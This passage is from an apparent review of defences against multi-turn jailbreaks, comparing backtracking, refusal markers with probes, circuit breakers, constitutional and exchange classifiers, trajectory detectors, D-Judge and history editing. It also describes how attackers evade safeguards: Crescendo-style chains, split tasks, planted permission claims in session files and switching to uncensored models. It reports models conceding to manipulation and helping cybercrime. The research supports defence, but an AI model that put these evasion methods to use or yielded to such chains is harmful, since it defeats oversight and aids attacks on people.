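| Harmful text left in the reply | −1 |

The researchers say these rewards encourage the model to write safe text directly. But a harmful passage followed by a good correction earns as much as a reply that was safe from the start, so the rewards alone give the model no reason to avoid writing the harmful passage. The software therefore has to hold back the latest text briefly, or users could read the harmful passage before it disappears.

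An attack that puts harmful text in the middle of a reply succeeded 68% to 81% of the time on five undefended Gemma and Llama models, and 3% to 7% of the time after this training. The first stage alone reduced the rate to 3% to 6%, so the second stage made almost no difference against this attack.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues did not test multi-turn attacks, and the main attacks that Sel and colleagues describe do not need a conversation. Backtracking suits conversations in one respect, because it removes only the model's unfinished reply and keeps everything the user has said. But the model must detect that its reply is harmful. By the end of a multi-turn attack, the earlier turns may make a harmful reply look benign, as they did to the activation classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, and then the model would not reset.

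### Checking again in the middle of a reply

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues prompt the model to reconsider as it writes. In training, the model learned to begin refusals right after the marker that opens each reply. The researchers found that inserting this marker again partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse there too.

The simpler version of their method needs no training. The software pauses, typically every 100 tokens, and makes a copy of the conversation. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it throws the copy away and continues the original reply.

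The other version adds the marker but generates no text. Instead, a linear classifier uses a weighted sum of the activation's components at the marker to classify the reply as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained it on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut off at many points. For Gemma-2-9B, the table shows the lowest and highest refusal rates across four sets of harmful requests, after the researchers supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

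| Defence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| Marker and a short continuation | 79.2–93.6% |
| Marker and a linear classifier | 99.7–100% |

With checks every 25 tokens, the classifier also reduced the average success rate of four single-prompt jailbreaks on this model from over 50% to 2%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 6.2% for the version that generates text. These false-alarm rates exclude the model's own refusals. It refused 14.0% of the harmless prompts even without the checks, which cannot reverse those refusals.

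A classifier check takes about as long as writing one token, roughly 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is. One check every 100 tokens would add about 1% to the writing time. A separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a reply of 10,000 tokens. The classifier's main drawbacks are that users may see some harmful text before the reply stops, and that it needs access to activations, which some commercial services do not provide.

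Harmful and harmless conversations had similar activations at the start of a reply. As the reply continued, the two kinds of conversation became easier to distinguish at an inserted marker but harder at the last ordinary token, which is why the marker matters. As in Husieva and Alvarez's study, the model evidently had information about the harm but made little use of it.

The main tests do not include manipulation chains. In a chain, the model complies even though the marker already appears before every reply, so the marker alone is not enough. A check halfway through the last reply might still work, because by then the model has written some of the harmful content. The check would be less useful if the chain drew out the information across several replies, none of which contained enough to look harmful.

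It is also unclear whether the classifier would still work after a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one that did not, but it read the words of the reply rather than an inserted marker. A simple test would be to run the marker check on chains that had already succeeded.

If no check raises an alarm, the software discards the temporary copy, so the conversation is unchanged. After an alarm, the user loses one reply and may see half an answer followed by an abrupt refusal, but the model keeps its memory of the earlier turns.

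### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change the activations themselves. In this method, developers fine-tune a model so that it processes harmful text differently from the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the main part of the loss as

loss = max(0, cos(a, a′))

where a is the original model's activation for a token of a harmful reply, and a′ is the new model's activation for the same token. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes them towards right angles, so that the activations no longer lead to the rest of the harmful answer. A second part of the loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original.

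In earlier research, various single-turn attacks against circuit breakers succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful aims against a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers, and 54.2% succeeded. The exact figure is uncertain because the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success.

Repeated attempts could account for much of this gap. Each attack had up to ten turns and could back up and try again ten times. If that amounted to 20 independent attempts with a 3.8% chance each, 54% of attacks would succeed. But repetition doesn't explain why circuit breakers helped only slightly here, when they had greatly reduced the success of single-turn attacks. The researchers conclude that the defence does not transfer well to conversations.

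Even outside multi-turn conversations, circuit breakers don't prevent all harmful answers. In tests by Sel and colleagues, attacks that put harmful text in the middle of a reply still succeeded 13–18% of the time. On a set of harmful questions from real users, circuit breakers lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 24–28% to 17–21%.

Circuit breakers are designed to respond to harmful content, not to weaken the model's memory of the conversation, and the second part of the loss protects everything else. Their weakness over many turns is that they miss harmful replies. It might help to add the final replies of manipulation chains to the harmful training examples, and long harmless conversations to the harmless ones so that the model doesn't learn to treat length as a sign of harm.

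### Removing the pull of an earlier answer

A different approach is to weaken the influence of a model's earlier answers, whether or not they are harmful. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 openly available models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, and found a way to remove most of it.

The experiment used yes/no questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. In the main version, the model plays a person answering an opinion survey. Armstrong gives it a first question, such as whether chess is a sport, and fills in the model's turn with "Yes" or "No". The model then answers a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The "Yes" and "No" conversations differ only in that one token, so it must cause any difference in the second answer.

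Armstrong measured the second answer in log odds:

ℓ = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

and defined the coupling between two questions as

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

If the probability that the model answers yes to the second question is 80% after "Yes" and 60% after "No", the coupling is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. A coupling of zero means the first answer had no effect.

Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. A first yes always made a second yes more likely in that Qwen3 model, but did so for only 19% of the question pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. A model can be consistent even when a first yes makes a second less likely, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable.

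The sign of the coupling also depended on the model's role. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. This is further evidence against the idea that saying yes once generally makes a model more likely to say yes again.

To find where the models stored the effect, Armstrong recorded the activation at the first answer and subtracted the version for "No" from the version for "Yes". This gave one direction per question. Averaging over many questions gave a single direction, g, for each model. The next step was to remove the information along g from each activation h:

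new h = h − (h·g − m)·g

Here g has length 1, h·g is the activation's component along g, and m is the average of h·g for ordinary text. The change sets every activation's component along g to m and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Armstrong applied this throughout the conversation, in a band of the model's layers.

Removing the direction g left at most 15% of the coupling in the 19 models trained to follow instructions. Removing a random direction left at least 75%, so the effect is specific to g. Results were similar in the three models without that training.

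In a few models, however, the change badly damaged the text. Many language models attend heavily to the first token of the context, whatever it is, and altering the activation there disrupts everything that follows. When Armstrong left the first token's activation unchanged, at most 14% of the coupling remained, and perplexity rose by no more than 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models. The table shows the five models that the original change damaged most.

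| Model | Rise in perplexity, all tokens changed | Rise in perplexity, first token spared | Coupling left, first token spared | Answers to single questions that stayed the same, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 14% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 7% | 91% |

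The last column shows a side effect that perplexity does not capture. The questions in that column came without any earlier answer, so there was no influence to remove, yet Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer to 40% of them. In some models, g apparently also carries a general tendency to say yes or no. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers, but their log odds still shifted. Scores on a test of general knowledge changed by between −3.5 and +1.3 points.

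None of this shows that the method would make a model safer. The experiment contained no harmful requests, the questions had only two possible answers, and Armstrong wrote the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. Armstrong also did not test tasks that depend on consistency across turns. He advises against using the method in real products without testing it on the intended task.

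It might not break many manipulation chains either. A concession in a chain is usually a long passage that supplies information for the next step, and a single yes/no direction could represent only a small part of it. In the attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the content of the earlier replies mattered more than whether the model had written them.

### Harmful commitments and useful memory

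Armstrong's method removes the influence of right answers as well as wrong ones, so it would weaken the e-reader assistant's correct advice, or an early refusal, as much as the refund bot's bad precedent. When Armstrong weakened the change or applied it to fewer layers, more of the coupling remained, but the method was no more selective between good and bad commitments.

Most of the other methods in this section leave useful memory alone because they respond to harmful content or to a likely refusal, but they can miss harm that the conversation makes look ordinary. They might work better combined with a method that reduces the influence of earlier answers. A check partway through a reply could trigger that reduction for that reply only. This would also limit the loss of helpfulness that Wolf and colleagues associate with steering.

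Researchers could test whether a method is selective by asking the model the same final question after three conversation histories. In the first, the model has made a harmful concession, in the second it has given a correct answer, and in the third it has rightly refused. A selective method would change the model's final answer only after the harmful concession.

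## Safeguards that watch, edit or end the conversation

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add separate software that reads the conversation. This software can block a reply, rewrite it, edit the chat history or end the chat. The approach works with any model, including one that has already started to yield to manipulation, but how well it works depends on how much of the conversation the software reads.

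### Filters that read one side

Suppose the refund customer's last message is "And the same for the television, please." A filter that reads only this message has nothing to flag, because what makes the request improper is in earlier turns. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since the same sentence is harmless in almost every other conversation. A filter on the model's replies does better because it can catch a harmful answer however the user obtained it, but only if the answer looks harmful by itself.

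Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier to check the input before the model replies and another to check the reply without seeing the input. Both were trained using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying certain chemicals is restricted. Language models wrote training questions and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by paraphrasing, translating and adding known jailbreaks. After every token of a reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the reply is stopped if the estimate passes a threshold.

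Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The strongest evidence of safety, from the human attacks, is therefore for the prototype rather than the version with the low refusal rate.

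### Reading the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing at Anthropic. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply made sense only to someone who had read the request. Both tricks resemble a manipulation chain in that no single part looks dangerous. They also made the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

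The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation before it. This took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they screened exchanges with a lighter classifier first and sent only the 10% or so that it flagged to the exchange classifier. A false alarm from the lighter classifier then uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt the user.

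In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, which adds little computation because it reads activations the protected model already computes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the final score combines the outputs of both. The probe and the language model work well together because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate language models.

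Training the probe raised the problem of whole-conversation labels again, because an exchange counts as harmful even if only its last part is. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get zₜ, its log odds of harm at token t, and give that token's error the weight

weight of token t = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens scored and τ is 1. If z is −4 during a harmless opening and 3 during a harmful passage, each token of the passage counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as one from the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange ends badly.

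The table compares the versions. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
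| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The safety improvement is less certain than the saving in computation. Testers found 13 jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The version with the probe had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is also too few to be conclusive. More encouragingly, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in about 1,700 hours, whereas testers had found four for the older system, after 27 hours on average. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a lightweight classifier first, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The tests also covered jailbreaks of all kinds, so they don't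 show how much of the improvement applies to manipulation chains.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but if errors were independent, about 1.5% of 30-turn conversations would still be interrupted. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they ran it themselves, so most of the improvement didn't come from reading the whole exchange. These classifiers guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most users will never notice them, but researchers such as those at the CDC might, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

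When a classifier stops a reply, the user sees it break off or disappear. The conversation loses fluency and topical continuity at that turn, but the earlier turns remain.

A filter that tracks the whole conversation isn't necessarily better than one that classifies each message separately, because it may use the history poorly. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences for GPT-4o against five multi-turn attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on an average of 58.3% of harmful aims. The best of three guards that classify messages separately reduced this to 40.4%, while two detectors that track risk over the whole conversation reduced it only to 50.2% and 54.2%. However, the researchers were promoting a rival defence, and these detectors are much smaller projects than Anthropic's.

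### Reading only the user's messages

Reading whole conversations takes a lot of compute, because the classifier has to process everything both sides have written. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) describes a multi-turn to single-turn (M2S) method that deletes the model's replies and puts the user's messages into a single list. For one classifier, this reduced the average conversation from 3,231 tokens to 173.

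Training becomes cheaper too. A classifier that learns to judge a conversation at every stage needs examples with one exchange, two exchanges and so on. If a user message has U tokens on average and a reply has R, a conversation of n exchanges produces

n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R)

tokens of training text, compared with about nU for the list. With ten exchanges and 100 tokens per message, that is 11,000 tokens against 1,000. But the saving comes partly from training on one list per finished conversation. The classifier gets no practice on unfinished conversations, where there is still time to break the chain.

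Kim trained three classifiers on 779 conversations and tested them on a separate set of multi-turn attacks. The table shows the share of attacks they detected.

| Classifier | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

The paper emphasises Qwen3Guard's improvement, but the same classifier detected only a third of the attacks when the list was numbered instead of bulleted. A classifier that had learned to recognise manipulation shouldn't depend on how a list is formatted. This test also has no false-alarm rate, so a classifier that flagged every conversation would score 100%. On a smaller set, LlamaGuard caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the 93 harmless conversations, but its results on the larger set suggest that it had learned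 something specific to the kind of data in the smaller one.

Without the replies, the classifier can't tell whether the model has begun to comply, as Kim acknowledges. A refund bot that granted every request and one that declined every request would produce the same list if the customer used the same words with both. This loss is especially serious for attacks like Crescendo that build on the model's answers. But the list puts the pieces of a split-up goal side by side, and it leaves out the replies that made some harmful answers look benign in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. A check of the list that takes little compute could determine when a full reading is needed. Compression doesn't make the conversation less coherent for ordinary users, since only the classifier reads the shortened version.

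### Detecting a chain from its path

Classifiers that look for harmful content can't act until some appears. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tries to predict whether an attack will succeed from the way the conversation moves. It turns each message into a vector, so a conversation becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. It then measures the path's shape, including its total length, the distance between its ends and how long it keeps moving in one direction along a single dimension. Simple classifiers use these measurements to separate successful attacks from failed ones.

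The data came from 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, with at most eight exchanges per attack. At first, the classifier mostly used length to tell successful attacks from failed ones, because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 exchanges on average, while failed ones always ran to eight. This difference explains its AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

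Ozmen and Majumdar removed this advantage by keeping only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long. The table compares their classifier with Llama Guard 4, which looks for unsafe content.

| Exchanges read | Path classifier, AUROC | Llama Guard 4, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

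So the path contains only a little early information that a content filter misses. The correction for length also removed most of the attacks that an early warning would need to catch. By the paper's figures, about 640 of the more than 5,200 successful attacks remained, and the rest had succeeded before the sixth exchange.

Even within this data, many of the alarms were wrong. With six exchanges, the best version caught 68% of the successful attacks, but only about a third of its alarms were for attacks that succeeded. Since 22% of the attacks succeeded, it must also have flagged about 40% of the failed ones. A service's operators might want to catch failed attacks too, so not all of these are false alarms in the usual sense. A more serious problem is that the data contain no harmless conversations. An ordinary lesson that moves from simple to advanced questions might follow a similar path,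 and nobody knows how often it would trigger the alarm.

A warning this weak shouldn't stop a conversation, but it could make other safeguards stricter. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest using it to adjust the sensitivity of a content filter. If a warning only triggers a closer check, harmless users would usually notice nothing.

### Misleading an automated attacker

Many multi-turn attacks are automated, with one model writing the messages and another, the judge, scoring each reply for harmfulness to show which messages are working. Gong and colleagues designed D-Judge to corrupt these scores. A small model rewrites every reply before the user receives it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that a judge will rate it as more harmful than it is. The attacker may then stop too early or continue from a message that made no real progress.

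To train the rewriter, the researchers produced several versions of the same reply and used Llama Guard to estimate how unsafe each one looked. The rewriter first learned to turn safer-looking versions into more harmful-looking ones, and DPO then strengthened this tendency. Another program checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If either doesn't imply the other, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

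The table shows attack success rates over 159 harmful aims. An attack succeeds if the victim model's reply is harmful before any rewriting, so D-Judge can't improve its results by disguising the final answer.

| Attack on GPT-4o | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 5.0% |
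| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 8.6% |

Much of D-Judge's protection comes from attackers stopping when the judge awards the top score. When the researchers let X-Teaming continue past that point, it succeeded on 30.8% of aims. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%. Telling the judge that the replies might have been rewritten made almost no difference.

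D-Judge doesn't make the model less willing to answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against an attacker who prepares the messages on another model and sends them without using feedback, though they report no test of this. Unlike most safeguards, it probably does worse against fixed scripts than against adaptive attackers. It should also do little against a person who can tell whether a reply contains the answer.

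The rewriter also changes replies to ordinary users. With rewriting, the average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.99 to 8.34, with the largest losses in writing and the humanities and a slight improvement in coding. The rewriting may have distorted the MT-Bench judge's scores, and scores on a test of following precise instructions hardly changed. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in normal conversations, so a 300-token reply would take about 2.4 seconds longer.

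The scores may also not show when rewriting removes a useful warning. The researchers' instructions for making a reply look more harmful include removing warnings and hedges, so an honest user with a medical question could lose an important caution unless the check on meaning caught the change. If the software saves the rewritten reply in the history, the model will continue from text that sounds more compliant than what it wrote. The conversation would probably stay fluent and on topic, but the user might notice a change of tone, and the model's later replies could drift towards it.

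### Changing what the model remembers

Software can also remove the earlier turns that make a harmful answer more likely. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, models complied less often with the same final request when part of the conversation history was missing. The various kinds of edit all leave fluency intact, but the loss of coherence depends on what the software deletes.

| Edit | Coherence lost | Who notices |
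|---|---|---|
| Remove the model's replies but keep the user's messages | Self-consistency | Users who refer to an earlier answer |
| Replace old turns with a summary | Self-consistency on details | Users who rely on something the summary left out |
| Remove only the exchanges that a classifier flags | Self-consistency about those exchanges | Users who mention them, including attackers |
| Start again from an empty context | Self-consistency and topical continuity | Anyone who expects the model to remember |

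The milder edits seem to do little harm to ordinary conversations. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of a model's replies often worked as well as the full text. But a summary written to keep a conversation useful might preserve what an attacker needs, such as a false profession or the results of the last step, and omit the model's caveats about them. If the same model writes the summary after it has begun to comply, it may present its concessions as settled decisions.

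Removing flagged exchanges is more precise. If software deleted the three exchanges that led to improper refunds, the bot would go back to its first statement of the rule and probably decline to refund the television. But if the customer then asked why the coat had been different, the bot would have no record of the coat and might deny having refunded it. To avoid this, the software could replace each deleted exchange with a short note saying that the bot had made an exception by mistake. The bot could then be honest about the change without reading its own earlier reasoning. The note might still influence the bot, since the models in *Contextual Drag* made more errors after a wrong draft even when told that it was wrong.

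The model could also change the subject, since Simhi and colleagues found much less persistence when topics kept shifting. But the conversation would lose topical continuity, and users would notice immediately.

Edits can also help attackers by removing refusals. In Ozmen and Majumdar's experiments, the attacking program could delete up to two exchanges in which the model had refused and try a different message from the same point. A safeguard that restarted every suspicious conversation from an empty context would do something similar for the attacker, though the attacker would lose the progress already made. It would also delete earlier signs that a user was in distress. A safer design would remove the model's concessions from the context but keep its refusals and any warning signs in a separate record. Nobody appears to have measured how well this would work against adaptive attackers.

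### Ending the conversation

The most drastic response is to end the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer chat applications (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It should not use it if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case Claude has welfare that abusive conversations could harm, but says it is also relevant to safeguards more broadly.

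Ending a chat breaks topical continuity completely, and the user is certain to notice. But Anthropic expects that the vast majority of users will never encounter its chat-ending feature, even when they discuss highly controversial subjects.

The same restrictions make it a weak defence against manipulation chains. Claude ends a conversation when a user persists after repeated refusals, but in a successful chain the model doesn't refuse. Users can also start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose long conversations, but it also lets an attacker return to just before the first refusal. Ending a conversation would be a stronger barrier if the service kept a record of the reason, but a false alarm would then affect an honest user's next chat.

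### Tasks split across conversations

Attackers can avoid all of these safeguards by spreading their work over several conversations. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from the computers of people who had used AI coding assistants for cybercrime. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that these people divided projects among sessions and files until no single request looked harmful. They did this with assistants from several companies, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. In one automated system, more than a dozen AI agents had separate roles, and none had the complete objective.

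The attackers rarely needed the patient persuasion that researchers test. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion techniques. According to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some people wrote such claims into files that the assistant loads at the start of every session. Mascellino describes a fraud operator who used such a file to mark all targets as approved in advance. Restarting from a clean context would not remove these claims, because the software would load the file again.

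Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker, probably of modest skill, who used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords and source code from 54 of them. The logs can't show how often safeguards work, because they come from people who were already using AI for crime.

A classifier that reads one whole conversation at a time can't detect an attack spread across several conversations if each is harmless by itself. H, the share of attackers' conversations that end in a harmful answer, could then be zero even though the attack succeeded. A company could look for connections between sessions on the same account, but it would have to keep and compare more of its users' conversations, and attackers can use several accounts or services. One operator in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model partway through a job, and that model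 completed the work.
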